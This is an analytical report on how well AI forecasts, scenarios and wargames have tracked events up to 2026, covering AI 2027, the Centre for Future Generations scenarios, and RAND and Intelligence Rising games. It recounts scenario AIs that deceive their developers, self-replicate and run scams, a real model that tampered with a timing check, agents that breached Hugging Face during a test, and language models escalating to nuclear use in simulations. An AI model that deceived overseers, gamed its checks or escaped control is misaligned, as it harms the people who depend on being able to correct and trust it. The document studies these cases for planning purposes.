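| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
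| **Average** | **9.7%** | **24.6%** |

If one treats the Olympiad as a yes-or-no question, a forecaster who gave it a 2.3% chance gets a Brier score of 2 × 0.977², or about 1.91 (the worst possible score is 2). An expert who gave it 8.6% gets 1.67, which is hardly better. The four mistakes were related, because all four outcomes depended on how fast language models improved, and anyone who misjudged that was likely to be wrong about all of them.

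The experts may have come closer on AI only because they expected more of technology in general. They did worse than the superforecasters on climate technology, which progressed more slowly than either group forecast. The median expert expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024 and the median superforecaster expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. Experts also expected machines to be capturing 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air each year, while superforecasters expected 0.32 million. The actual figure was 0.01 million. Over all the settled questions, the two groups were about equally accurate.

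Individual forecasters in both groups failed to beat two simple rules, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. Taking the median of all the forecasts improved accuracy by roughly one standard deviation, but the median still did not beat the trend rule. The institute points out that many of the questions favoured simple rules because they concerned slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that did not happen.

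A planner can therefore get a decent first estimate of a technical trend by extending its past course. There is no such trend to extend when the question is whether a company will stop training a model, and none of the AI results that the institute highlights concerns a decision of that kind. Participants' accuracy was also unrelated to how dangerous they thought AI was, so we can't yet tell from the tournament whose long-range fears deserve more weight. More questions resolve in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will by then affirm that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave that a 1% chance and experts 9%.

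### Too high in 2025, perhaps too low in 2026

A forecaster who decided after the tournament to expect faster progress would have overshot in 2025, at least on tests. SWE-bench Verified measures whether a model can fix real software bugs. According to AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026), people who answered a forecasting survey expected the best score to reach 88% by the end of 2025, but it reached 81%. But the same people predicted only about half the revenue that the leading AI companies earned.

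A forecaster writing at Planned Obsolescence, a blog about AI, found the same pattern in her December 2024 predictions, which were somewhat too optimistic about test scores and much too pessimistic about revenue. She notes that the usual complaint is the reverse, that people underrate progress on tests and overrate how useful AI is in practice.

One year's overshoot is weak evidence, and Epoch AI argues in *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* that forecasters as a whole shouldn't revise their views much because of it. Individuals may have more to learn, because people who expected human-level AI before 2030 also tended to predict higher scores on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. But someone can expect rapid gains on tests and still think human-level AI is decades away, if they believe test scores are a poor guide to when it will arrive.

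By 2026 the error may have changed direction again, since one forecast for the end of the year already looks low. The Forecasting Research Institute also runs a standing panel of experts. In April and May 2026, the panel's median forecast was that the best 80% time horizon would rise from a baseline of 1.5 hours to 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On 8 May, one model's 80% time horizon was measured at 3 hours 6 minutes. Time horizons have tended to grow by doubling, and counted in doublings, 89% of the expected growth had already happened with almost eight months left in the year.

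A median also does not show how far apart the panellists' forecasts were. If a quarter of them had expected ten hours, the panel would have given planners useful warning even though its median was too low. A government that read only the median, or planned only for that outcome, would miss the warning.

### Survey dates for human-level AI

The longest series of expert forecasts comes from AI Impacts, a research group that has repeatedly asked published machine learning researchers when machines will outperform humans at every task. In the 2016 survey, the combined answers gave a 50% chance of this happening by 2061. That date was 2060 in the 2022 survey and 2047 in the 2023 survey.

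*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al.) reports a 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers. Their combined answers gave a 10% chance that unaided machines would outperform humans at every task by 2027, and a 50% chance by 2047. The range is much more informative than the median, because a minister who hears only "2047" may leave the matter to her successors, whereas a 10% chance within four years would justify some preparation at once.

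Wording made an even larger difference. The researchers asked some respondents when every occupation would become fully automatable, which should happen fairly soon after machines do every task better than people. Their combined answer was 2116, which is 69 years after the 2047 forecast for tasks. Nobody can check either forecast yet, but people with a settled view of AI's future wouldn't have given answers so far apart.

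In results published in June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's panel gave median dates for artificial general intelligence of 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters. These dates assume that it arrives before 2100. The institute used a demanding definition, under which AI must outperform the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The dates look similar to the AI Impacts dates but are not directly comparable with them.

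### AI 2027 and its two endings

Panels and surveys give dates but don't describe how anyone would behave in the meantime. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025, tries to do both. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and Eli Lifland, a leading competitive forecaster, wrote it with three co-authors. They called themselves highly uncertain and hoped the story would "rhyme with reality" enough to help people prepare.

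The story follows an invented American company, OpenBrain, and its Chinese rival, DeepCent. OpenBrain trains AI systems that are especially good at AI research and uses them to build better ones, until in 2027 they do most of the research themselves. China steals one of the models. That autumn, researchers find signs that the newest system, Agent-4, is deceiving them, and someone leaks a memo about it to the press. A committee of company leaders and government officials has to decide whether to keep using Agent-4 or slow down and investigate.

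The scenario divides at that decision. In the "race" ending, the committee fears losing its lead over China and continues development. Agent-4 designs a successor that is loyal to Agent-4 rather than to people, and by 2030 AI has killed nearly everyone. In the "slowdown" ending, the company restricts Agent-4, confirms that the AI was working against it, and builds systems whose reasoning people can read. Humanity survives and the United States reaches a deal with China, although a very small group ends up with enormous power.

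The writers therefore gave monthly figures for test scores, revenue and computing power, but left the decision open and wrote a version of the story for each choice.

AI 2027 is so detailed that the whole story is improbable, because each added detail is another thing that could be wrong. Tversky and Kahneman's forecasters in Istanbul overlooked this. Lifland accepts it in AXRP's podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), where he says that a vague account is more likely to be true but a detailed one gives people specific hypotheses to examine. The team aimed for the most plausible story they could write at that level of detail, with a timeline close to Kokotajlo's median when they began writing.

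### What "65% of the pace" means

In early 2026 the team graded its predictions for 2025 and concluded that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace. For each numerical prediction, the team estimated how fast actual progress was compared with the scenario, with 1 meaning on schedule and 0.5 meaning half as fast, so the 65% is not the share of predictions that came true.

In the story, a company is worth $500 billion in June 2025, two months after publication. OpenAI was worth $300 billion at publication and $500 billion by October, so reaching that valuation took about three times as long as in the story.

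Seven of the 15 predictions concerned computing power, which was mostly on schedule. Weighting every prediction equally would give a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. To keep computing power from dominating, the graders preferred to average within each category first, which gave between 58% and 66%. Their reason is sensible, since the main doubt about AI timelines is how much capability a given amount of computing power will produce. But the choice of weights changed the result by more than most of the individual surprises would have.

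| AI 2027's claim about 2025 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 85% on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025 | Best score 74.5% |
| Leading company earns $18 billion a year | OpenAI reached about $20 billion |
| Leader is 3 to 9 months ahead of rivals | Top US companies within about 2 months of one another |
| Agents impress in demonstrations but are unreliable in use | Broadly right |
| Assistants that book and buy things struggle to win users | Right |

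The SWE-bench miss may reflect flaws in the test as much as the abilities of AI. OpenAI audited the problems that models kept failing and reported in February 2026 that more than half had faulty checks that rejected correct answers.

The time-horizon score depends on which version of the forecast one grades. The 80% time horizon for coding grew at 1.04 times the rate predicted by a typical run of the team's original model that matched the scenario's speed, so that forecast was almost exactly right. It grew at 0.66 times the rate in the curve the team had published, which contained an error, so that curve rose about 50% too fast.

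The forecast for "uplift", the amount by which AI speeds up AI research, did worst. AI Futures Project says it set the starting value too high because METR had not yet published an experiment in which experienced programmers took longer with AI tools than without them. Its estimate for late 2025 was about the same as its original estimate for early 2025. One critic took the 17% score for uplift to mean that AI was providing 17% of the predicted help. One of the scenario's writers replied on the blog Second Thoughts that the score describes pace and is low mainly because the team had revised its estimate of the starting point.

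The pace matters because the team used it to revise its dates. The scenario reaches superintelligence at the end of 2027, 32 months after publication. At 65% of the pace, that takes

32 / 0.65 ≈ 49 months,

which leads to the middle of 2029. Allowing for slower growth in computing power and staff, the team moved the end point to mid-2030. It later revised the pace to "more like 75%", and then to between 70% and 90%. The simple division would then put the end point between early 2028 and early 2029. All of this assumes that the scenario has the right stages in the right order and only the speed is in doubt, which a year of data about its opening chapters can't establish.

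### Other people's grades

*Checking in on AI-2027*, written in autumn 2025, estimated that real events were about one month behind the scenario. After six months, that is roughly 83% of the scenario's pace, noticeably faster than the scenario's writers estimated.

The scenario's non-numerical predictions are more open to doubt. The team judged most of them on schedule but admitted that some were already true when it published them, such as the prediction that companies would write specifications for how their models should behave. Other claims fail Scoblic and Tetlock's clairvoyance test. One reader of the grading pointed out that "frequently updated" models could mean a new version every day or every two months, so almost any outcome would count. Another complaint was that the graders described a narrow lead without naming the company that held it.

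The same reader observed that new coding models now seem to reach the public within about a month of completion. If so, this is a more serious miss than a low test score, because the plot depends on a company secretly improving its systems for months while officials and rivals know little about them. A short delay before release would give outsiders more time to react.

Kokotajlo's 2021 blog post *What 2026 Looks Like* anticipated American restrictions on selling chips to China. He expected them in mid-2024, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, but they came in late 2022. He also expected AI to beat people at the negotiation game Diplomacy in 2025, which happened in 2022. He predicted a rise in AI propaganda that did not happen. The Astral Codex Ten blogger, who helped write *AI 2027* and so had an interest in a favourable verdict, concludes that Kokotajlo got nearly everything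 right. Despite the error in timing, the chip restrictions are still a rare case of a forecaster publicly naming an important government decision before it was made.

### The five European scenarios

Özcan and colleagues' July 2025 scenarios contain fewer numbers than *AI 2027* but cover far more kinds of future. The dates for several of their claims have now passed.

In Plateau, investors lose interest in ever-larger AI projects, and general-purpose agents stay slow and easily distracted through 2026. Events have not matched this scenario. The Government Office for Science reports that the largest technology companies more than doubled their capital spending between 2023 and 2025. It also cites METR's finding that the 50% time horizon for software tasks grew from about 4 minutes in March 2024 to 12 hours in February 2026. Plateau was more accurate about a smaller matter, how AI would be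 trained. It described systems learning to trick the software that grades them, and the Centre's researchers could already cite a model that had tampered with a timing function to make its work look faster.

Take-off did much better on technology. It placed a major leap in software agents in February 2026, the same month as METR's 12-hour figure. It also predicted that companies would concentrate on automating their own research. In Big AI, three American companies are nearly level in late 2025 with two more close behind, which is closer to what happened than OpenBrain's comfortable lead.

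Some of the scenarios' claims cannot be checked. In Plateau, the largest models have used well over 10²⁷ calculations in training by mid-2026, but companies rarely publish such figures. In Arms Race, the United States begins a secret programme in late 2026 that only 200 people know about, and the public record would look much the same whether or not this were true.

Diplomacy gives the most detail about people's choices. In late 2027 an AI agent called Nova, which a user has told to make quick profits, copies itself to rented servers and starts running scams. It makes about $140,000 before anyone stops it. The American president then asks companies to pause the deployment of new models. Governments hold an emergency summit, and the US and Chinese presidents set up a hotline for AI security. In February 2029 the most cautious American company announces that it can't make its newest model safe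 enough to release, and asks both governments to ban models above a certain level, including those used only inside companies.

Even this story is hard to score because its summary and narrative disagree. In the summary, safety tests on an American model prompt a pause in development before a second incident in 2027. In the narrative, those tests only delay a release, and a broader pause does not come until Nova.

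These scenarios aren't fully independent of *AI 2027*. The Centre for Future Generations thanks Kokotajlo and Lifland among its advisers. When the two works agree, they may be drawing on the same ideas.

### Official scenarios from Britain and the OECD

The Government Office for Science's *AI 2030 Scenarios Report* describes five futures that officials developed in 2023 with help from more than 70 experts. In one, AI Disappoints, companies struggle to use AI and investors look elsewhere. In two others, very capable systems behave unpredictably or become too general for anyone to test properly. The remaining two involve workforce disruption and a "Wild West" of many competing systems, some built for crime.

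This set's concerns about unpredictable agents and models too broad to test still apply. But in the AI Disappoints scenario, the best systems of 2030 are only slightly beyond the generative AI of the early 2020s, a level that agents able to work for hours had already passed by early 2026. The set was meant to cover seven years, but after three the office replaced it and raised the lower end of the capability range. Even the lowest capability score in the new set describes systems substantially better than today's.

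In early 2026, the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, published four trajectories for AI to 2030, in which progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates. At least one is bound to be roughly right, since together they cover nearly every speed of progress. They help officials think about how capable AI might become, but they don't describe how developers or governments would respond.

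### Five events of 2026

The events of 2026 allow a harder test of forecasts and scenarios. In July, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. OpenAI and Anthropic paused some of their training and testing over the following weeks, and employees of AI developers wrote a letter about pacing the technology. In late September, the United States announced a channel with China for dealing with AI incidents, and six technology companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House on internal controls and outside audits.

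| Event | AI 2027 | Centre for Future Generations | UK set of 2023 | OECD trajectories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agents reach outside systems | Partly: an ability that worries researchers in 2027 | **Yes**: Nova, late 2027 | Partly: unpredictable agents, no such event | Outside its subject |
| Developers pause | **Yes**, in one ending, late 2027 | **Yes**, from late 2027, at the president's request | Not a named uncertainty | Outside its subject |
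| Employees' letter on pacing | Partly: a leaked memo, late 2027 | Partly: a whistleblower, and activism by technology workers, 2027 | Not a named uncertainty | Outside its subject |
| Voluntary White House accord | Partly: officials join a company's oversight committee, 2027 | Partly: officials join company boards, by early 2027 | Not a named uncertainty | Outside its subject |
| US–China channel | Partly: a treaty, in one ending, 2028 | **Yes**: a presidential hotline, by early 2029 | Partly: more or less cooperation in general | Outside its subject |

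The Centre's set does best, with three clear matches and two partial ones. Its match on the accord is closer than the word "partial" suggests. In Take-off, between early 2026 and early 2027, companies accept government officials on their boards because they prefer partnership to regulation.

All three of its clear matches came sooner than in the scenarios. The agents' break-in was more than a year early, and the US–China channel may have been just as early. The American chip restrictions also arrived before Kokotajlo expected them. Four cases chosen with hindsight can't establish a rule, but they suggest that scenario writers may delay dramatic moves until the AI in the story is powerful enough to justify them, whereas real companies and governments react to less serious warnings. A planner who waited until the scenario's date to prepare for such moves would be late.

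The scenarios also attributed some actions to the wrong people. In Diplomacy, the president calls for the pause, but in 2026 the companies stopped on their own initiative. Individual employees speak out in several of the scenarios, but in none do they organise across the industry. A government that expects to order a pause will work on its legal powers, but if it expects companies to pause by themselves, it needs a way to find out what has stopped and for how long.

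In *AI 2027*, a committee makes a single decision that leads to either a race or a slowdown. Nothing closely comparable has happened so far. OpenAI paused some training for two weeks in August, restarted its largest run at the end of that month, and paused again in September. This fits neither ending, and a plan built around the two endings would not cover a developer that keeps stopping and starting.

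Events have also matched parts of different scenarios from the Centre. Technical progress has looked most like Take-off, in which companies push aside warnings about safety, while the political response has looked more like Diplomacy. A ministry that tested a policy against each scenario separately would not have tested it against this combination, even though each part appeared in one of the scenarios.

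*The closing window for AI governance*, from the Centre for Future Generations, argues that serious international cooperation might become feasible only after incidents grave enough to force leaders to act. The order of events fits this prediction, because the break-in came in July and the channel followed in September. But the two presidents also discussed trade and military matters at the same summit, and they might have agreed on a channel without any break-in.

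### Can a scenario be wrong?

Scenario writers often object to this kind of scoring because they never meant their scenarios as predictions, and the Government Office for Science adds that the real future will contain elements of several scenarios. On this view, a scenario such as Plateau is meant to help people prepare and should not be judged by whether it came true.

The objection holds for a single scenario. The Centre included Plateau in case investors stopped spending, so it shouldn't be blamed because they continued. But the set as a whole is meant to present the futures a plan has to cope with, so it has failed if it left out what actually happened.

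The updated British set has a similar omission. The office lists capability as one of six main uncertainties and asks whether a shortage of computing power, data or algorithms will constrain progress. In both of its slower scenarios, such shortages slow progress after 2028, in one case after a geopolitical conflict disrupts supplies. Developers don't choose to slow down in either scenario. The office published the set on 15 June 2026, and about two months later OpenAI announced its first pause. A two-week pause may make no difference to AI in 2030, so the omission matters little in a description of that year, but it mattered a lot for an official who had to decide in August how to respond.

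A set can also avoid omissions by being too vague to help, as the OECD's four speeds show. Forecasters have a formula that penalises this. If someone is 80% sure that a quantity will fall between a lower and an upper limit, her score is

width of the range + 10 × distance by which the outcome missed it,

and lower is better. The 10 comes from dividing 2 by the 20% chance she allowed for a miss. Suppose that one forecaster expects a company to earn between $40 billion and $60 billion next year, and another says between nothing and $300 billion. If it earns $65 billion, the first forecaster is wrong and scores 20 + 10 × 5 = 70. The second is right and scores 300. The narrow range remains the better one until revenue passes $88 billion.

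Scenario sets rarely come with a stated confidence, so nobody can apply the formula to them directly. The principle still explains why the Centre's story about Nova was more useful than a general statement that AI might act unexpectedly, even though the story was wrong by more than a year. An official who had worked through it in 2025 would already have asked who contacts the company, who shuts down the servers and what to tell Beijing.

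The table of matches probably overstates how well all the sets that describe people's choices match real events. Anyone who knows what happened can find something similar in ten eventful endings, and whether a leaked memo resembles an employees' letter is subjective. The table also counts only real events that the scenarios included, and leaves out the many scenario events that haven't occurred, such as the Chinese theft of an American model in both *AI 2027* and Arms Race, which isn't due until 2027.

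*AI 2027* is easier to judge fairly because it made many of its predictions in numbers, in advance. These predictions cover technology and money but hardly any decisions. Other writers could include in each scenario a few decisions, with predicted dates, that an outsider could confirm, such as a developer announcing that it has stopped a training run, or two governments naming the officials who will answer an AI hotline.

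## Simulation games with players as developers and governments

*AI 2027* is a scenario whose writers chose both the American company's actions and China's responses. In a simulation game, different people play the developers, governments and other actors and decide in turn as the scenario unfolds, so a player who proposes an export ban learns within the hour how the team playing China responds. Green's role-plays of smaller disputes matched the real decision about twice as often as game theorists' forecasts did. Games about AI cannot yet be checked this way because there is no real outcome to compare them with.

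### One turn of Intelligence Rising

Researchers from Oxford, Cambridge and elsewhere turned Intelligence Rising from a loose role-play into a structured game in 2019. *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025) describes its rules and draws lessons from 43 games. Four teams usually play the US government, the Chinese government and two technology companies, such as Alphabet and Tencent. Each team has a budget and scores for soft power (influence), hard power (military force) and cyber power.

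A turn represents about two years. Each team chooses two policy actions, which can be anything the players think of, and divides its research effort among technologies. If the US team uses one policy action to try to win the next election, it has only one left for everything else, including AI.

A technology tree shows which advances depend on which. It has two lanes, one for AI that handles language and models the world, and one for AI that learns by trial and error in increasingly complex environments. Transformative AI is at the fourth and highest level.

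In an invented example of a turn, Alphabet and the Chinese government agree to share safety research. Alphabet announces that its researchers will focus on safety, but secretly tells the facilitator to put most of them to work on the next level of the language lane. China publicly pays for new chip factories and secretly orders its hackers to break into Alphabet's systems. Each team commits to its actions before it knows what the others have chosen, and the facilitator then resolves them all at once. She weighs China's cyber power against Alphabet's and rolls a die. If the hackers succeed, China gets Alphabet's research and learns that Alphabet lied.

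Alphabet's new products then cause problems, such as disinformation or lost jobs, called "concerns" in the game. A team can use an action to deal with a concern, but if nobody does, global stability falls. Stability starts at 7 out of 10 and may be down to 2 or 3 by the fourth turn. If it reaches zero, everyone loses.

A team that reaches the top level decides whether to deploy its system, and a die roll determines whether the system is safe. Several teams often reach that level on the final turn, and each rolls separately. If any of the systems is unsafe, the game ends badly. So if three teams each have an 80% chance of building a safe system, the chance that all three systems are safe is 0.8³, or about 51%.

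### What happened in 43 games

The three facilitators had all helped design the game. They ran it for almost 200 hours between September 2020 and July 2024, averaging about four and a half hours per game. Most games had 8 to 12 players. Hosts included think tanks, university courses, AI companies and insurers. In at least 39 games, some players worked in AI development or governance or were training to do so.

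The lessons depend heavily on the facilitators' memories, because they filled in a report form after only 17 of the games and wrote reports for clients after about a quarter. Each facilitator listed what they had learned, and a colleague who had not run any of the games helped them sort the answers into groups. People tend to remember dramatic endings better than dull ones, so the lists may overstate how often games ended in disaster.

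Theft of AI models and research secrets was among the most common events. The victims usually did not notice, and players who had led for hours discovered near the end that they had no lead. Surprisingly often, one alliance was ahead in research and the other in cyber power, which made a late theft tempting and likely to succeed. The facilitators noticed that building up military force caused less instability than building up cyber power. They suggest this may be because rivals could see the military build-up, whereas teams often developed cyber power in secret.

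Agreements to slow down or to develop transformative AI jointly were rare and fragile. When teams signed one, the facilitator secretly asked each team whether it would comply and told it how easy cheating would be under the agreed inspections. Usually at least one team with a lot of research capacity cheated. Talks that began in the last turn seldom produced terms that both states could accept. Games went best when states recognised the danger early, built trust over several turns and agreed on strict verification.

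Sudden crises also changed the course of games. In about a third of the most recent games, China seized Taiwan's chip factories by force, which slowed the American companies but did not stop them. In quite a few games, the alliance that was about to lose the race attacked the leader before it could deploy transformative AI, fearing that the leader could then dictate terms to them permanently.

No team delayed deployment because of imminent safety concerns, even though at least one team argued for caution in almost every game. In nearly all of them, the facilitator also explicitly offered the deploying team the choice of waiting.

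The rules may explain part of this. A team that waits on the final turn gives up its prize, because it has no later turn to deploy a safer system. A real company expects to be in business next year, and when OpenAI paused some of its training in 2026, it could expect to start again. Players did sometimes agree to pause before anyone had reached the top level, and Gruetzemacher and colleagues report that this often prevented a catastrophe. The games are therefore stronger evidence that stopping gets harder as the prize gets closer than they are that developers will never stop.

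### Games in which the rival follows a script

RAND runs a series of AI games called Infinite Potential. In several of them, all the players sit on a simulated Principals Committee, the cabinet-level group that advises the US president in an emergency. Someone playing the National Security Advisor leads the discussion. Nobody plays China, and the scenario determines its moves.

*Wargaming an AGI cyber surprise*, a newsletter article about RAND's report, describes one of these games, *Cyber Surprise*. In the game, American intelligence discovers that China has an AI system that can find and repair weaknesses in software. American spies begin to lose access to Chinese networks. Within a week, cyberattacks hit American banks, factories and telephone companies, and Taiwan suffers crippling disruption just before a typhoon. The evidence points to Beijing, but the attacks could also come from a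 third party or from an AI system that its operators no longer control.

RAND ran six sessions in 2025, some with former senior national security officials. Many players wanted to sabotage the Chinese system or use their remaining access to it before they lost it, and some suggested stealing the model. Several described the situation as "use it or lose it". They feared falling behind permanently and thought this justified taking risks even if China might retaliate.

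Nobody played China, so it could not retaliate against any of this. The sessions are useful evidence that experienced people may recommend an attack when they have a few hours and poor information. They can't show whether the attack would have worked, or whether the same people would have recommended a second one after seeing China's response.

This difference in design determines what a game can teach. When all the players are on one side and the rival follows a script, the game tests readiness, meaning whether they know who is in charge, what they are allowed to do and what information they lack. When rival teams make their own moves, the game can show how the sides respond to each other, including with moves the designers did not expect.

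| Game | Number played | What the players respond to |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence Rising | 43 | The choices of rival teams |
| Cyber Surprise | 6 | A written scenario |
| Societal Warfare | 7 | A written scenario |
| Robot Insurgency | 4 | A written scenario |
| Economic Crisis, and Business and Civil Society | 26 | Written scenarios |
| European games | 17 | Written scenarios |

*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes the four runs of Robot Insurgency, which also used the Principals Committee. RAND's *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Societal Warfare Games* covers seven two-hour games that used it too. In those games, China spreads propaganda that exploits American anger about AI and lost jobs, and then physical attacks on AI infrastructure begin. The players included former federal officials, law students,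 academics and RAND researchers, and dedicated notetakers recorded the discussions on a standard form.

The players struggled to decide who was behind the attacks in time to respond usefully. They also found that state and local officials might face such a campaign first, without clear lines of communication to Washington. A one-sided game can reveal problems like these because the players run into them during the session.

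RAND also reports that hostile propaganda succeeded because people already distrusted the government and AI companies, not because it was convincing. A game of this kind gives much weaker support for that claim, because the American public didn't take part and its reaction came from the scenario or the players' opinions.

The same caution applies to the 26 games on economic disruption that RAND held between April 2025 and May 2026. Each usually had 10 to 16 players and lasted two hours. An internal AI tool combined the notes, and people then checked the result. According to RAND's *Infinite Potential—Insights on Economic and Societal Impacts Across Two Scenarios*, players in nearly every game warned that AI could displace workers much faster than retraining or unemployment programmes could respond. They also worried that falling employment would reduce income tax revenue just as demand for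 public spending rose. But the scenarios presented an economic crisis caused by AI, so the players' agreement is weak evidence of how likely such a crisis is.

The games' policy advice is more useful than their forecasts. RAND recommends that governments approve emergency spending in advance, to start once job losses pass a set level. Adaptive planners call this kind of threshold a trigger. RAND also recommends that governments learn to evaluate frontier AI themselves instead of relying on what developers report. The players found no easy answer to the rivalry with China, because faster adoption of AI might cause unrest at home, while with slower adoption the United States might lose its economic and political position.

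RAND has also combined the results of 26 games played between June 2025 and February 2026, using five scenarios. Besides Cyber Surprise and Business and Civil Society, the scenarios covered European energy, the geopolitics of energy on the Korean peninsula, and a scenario called Remote Control. RAND separately published the results of the 17 games with European players or settings. The reports' totals can't be added together because some scenarios appear in more than one report.

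Another RAND game, Tsunami, is about relations between states. RAND's *Insights from the Development and Play of Tsunami* (2025) describes it as a way to explore how national leaders might make decisions as they bring artificial general intelligence into their societies amid economic, military and cultural problems. The game is closer to the central difficulty of planning for AI than one about a crisis inside a single government, but its results also depend more on how well the players can imagine foreign leaders.

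### What the rules put into the results

A game's apparent findings can also be its designers' own assumptions. Time's *The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks* describes a game in which a team representing the United States blocked all exports of chips to China. The moderator then announced that the ban had raised the odds of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan. Because the moderator decided this effect, nobody could learn from the game whether a real ban would make an invasion more likely.

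Several of the patterns in Intelligence Rising have a similar origin.

| Pattern | What the designers or facilitators supplied | What the players supplied |
|---|---|---|
| Companies outpace governments | Companies race ahead and cause problems unless governments act early | Government teams reacted late and with few new ideas |
| China takes over its AI companies more easily than the US does | American attempts face extra checks, such as opposition in Congress | The Chinese government and company teams planned together, though nobody told them to |
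| Agreements break down | Each signatory gets a secret chance to cheat | At least one usually took it |
| Thefts upset the race | Teams can build cyber power in secret and use it to steal research | Teams often chose theft and neglected their own defences |

The right-hand column contains the better evidence because it shows what the players chose. The designers decided that slow governments would fall behind, so we learn nothing new from that outcome. The players were free to regulate early but mostly didn't. They knew that AI would advance quickly in the game, and many of them knew the field well, yet some government teams were still working on misinformation and data rules while companies were close to transformative AI.

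Axios' *Seeing the future of AI — through a board game* (2025) goes too far in reporting that the project "validates growing alarm" about runaway competition. People who were already worried about AI races built the game and gave the teams explicit ways to win, so it can illustrate how a race might get out of hand but isn't independent evidence that one will.

The designers made AI progress in the game faster than they expected it to be in reality, partly so that players would take the possibility of rapid change seriously. By 2024, they thought this faster pace had been more accurate than their own estimates. Their choice of actors was less successful, because the game centred on large companies such as Alphabet and Microsoft, while start-ups developed many of the most innovative systems.

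### Who plays, and for what stakes

The organisers of Intelligence Rising found most of their groups by word of mouth. All five conference games took place within the effective altruism movement, whose members are unusually concerned about the risks of AI. Such players are probably more careful than an average executive or minister, which makes their failure to delay deployment more worrying.

Other biases work in the opposite direction. Players face no real consequences when they gamble with the future of humanity, so it is easier for them to take risks. League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, add that games give players a strong bias towards action that real decision-makers don't share. People who have set aside an afternoon for a game probably don't want to spend it waiting. The opposing biases may partly cancel out, but nobody knows how large any of them is.

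The players' nationality is a clearer problem. Most came from Europe and North America, and many were noticeably less comfortable playing Chinese leaders than Western ones. They tended to portray China as steadier than the United States and at least as serious about safety. Over the years, the facilitators became more willing to accept a world in which China wins the race, as long as an agreement protects the independence of Western states. They may be right, but they learned little about China from the games, which mostly showed them how Westerners interested in AI safety imagine it.

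The 43 games also had no control group. They differed in players, facilitators and year, so nobody can tell which of these caused a particular ending. For instance, the facilitators report that a change from a Democratic to a Republican president usually disrupted cooperation. Testing this would require many similar groups, with the election winner chosen at random. League and Dawson found that most of the wargames labelled analytic in their review lacked adequate control baselines, largely because human players are expensive.

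### Possibilities and probabilities

Defenders of games reply that a game is meant to reveal what could happen and how people reason about it, not to estimate how often it would happen. Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, argue that when organisers run a game only once or twice, much of its value lies in how and why players reach their decisions, so they consider the discussion after the game essential. Girven, writing for RAND's centre on the geopolitics of artificial general intelligence, similarly describes its reports as evidence of how people reason under extreme technological uncertainty.

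This is a good reply, and it explains why a single game can be worth playing. If one team finds a way around an export ban that no official had considered, the official can prepare for it without knowing whether it is likely. But even for finding possibilities, the number of games matters. A move that one group in ten would think of has a

1 − 0.9⁶ ≈ 47%

chance of appearing at least once in six games, and a 99% chance of appearing in 43. This assumes that the groups think independently. Groups who know one another and have read the same books will miss the same moves however often they play.

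The defence also requires reporting the results with restraint. Gruetzemacher and colleagues describe some events as happening "almost always" or "usually", and base policy recommendations on them, including one that governments should prepare early for the option of nationalising AI companies. These frequencies are from the game, but a reader can easily take them for real-world probabilities.

Organisers could test whether games find new possibilities. Before each game, they could ask several experts to list every important move they expect, then seal the lists. Afterwards, they would count the plausible moves players made that no expert had listed. If there were hardly any, a morning of discussion would have been just as useful and much cheaper.

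### Language models as players

Using language models as players removes much of the cost of these games. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three models play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 simulated crises. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, and chose a public signal and a private action, which could differ. The models wrote about 780,000 words of reasoning, roughly three times the recorded deliberations of President Kennedy's advisers during the Cuban missile crisis. By comparison, the facilitators of Intelligence Rising had forms for fewer than half of their games. However, League and Dawson caution that models may misreport their reasoning.

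At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of Payne's games, and no model ever chose to give way or withdraw, even under acute pressure. But the results changed sharply when games had a deadline. Claude Sonnet 4 beat GPT-5.2 in all three of their games without a deadline and lost all three with one. GPT-5.2 seemed passive when it had unlimited time, but was willing to use strategic nuclear weapons when a deadline meant it would otherwise lose. A researcher who had run only one kind of game would have misjudged both models.

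League and Dawson, of Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, got a very different result. They placed two nuclear-armed countries in a border crisis and let the AI players set their own aims. The players avoided war, and did so again after one side received more tactical nuclear weapons. Then the researchers told that side to settle the dispute on its own terms, and nuclear war followed.

League and Dawson think models escalate because of the objectives they receive. Panda and Reddie attribute escalation to the texts models learn from, which contain far more about threats and deterrence than about backing down. League and Dawson admit that they can't yet tell which explanation is right, since they ran each version only a few times. Their players could also invent moves, while Payne's chose from a menu.

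Running the same model more times gives a more precise estimate of how that model behaves but does not remove its biases. League and Dawson propose using one fixed version of a model in one scenario and changing only the objectives and the type of moves available, which they estimate would take a few hundred runs. AI players can complete hundreds of runs in hours, whereas people would need months for a few dozen.

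Their suspicion about objectives is relevant to human games too, because Intelligence Rising also gives its teams explicit victory conditions. Some of its races and last-minute attacks may come from the scoring. Organisers could have language models play the game hundreds of times with those conditions and hundreds of times without them. If the conditions made a large difference, it would be worth paying for a smaller number of human games to find out whether people respond the same way.

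That second step is necessary because a game between language models provides data about language models, as Panda and Reddie point out. League and Dawson accept this but think models deserve study as decision-makers in their own right, because governments will probably rely on AI advice in future crises. *AI as Strategist* (2026), which reports experiments of this kind, suggests that AI agents might exchange dozens of moves a day and drift towards conflict even when they recognise the danger. A crisis between governments with such advisers could move too fast for the people in charge to keep up with.

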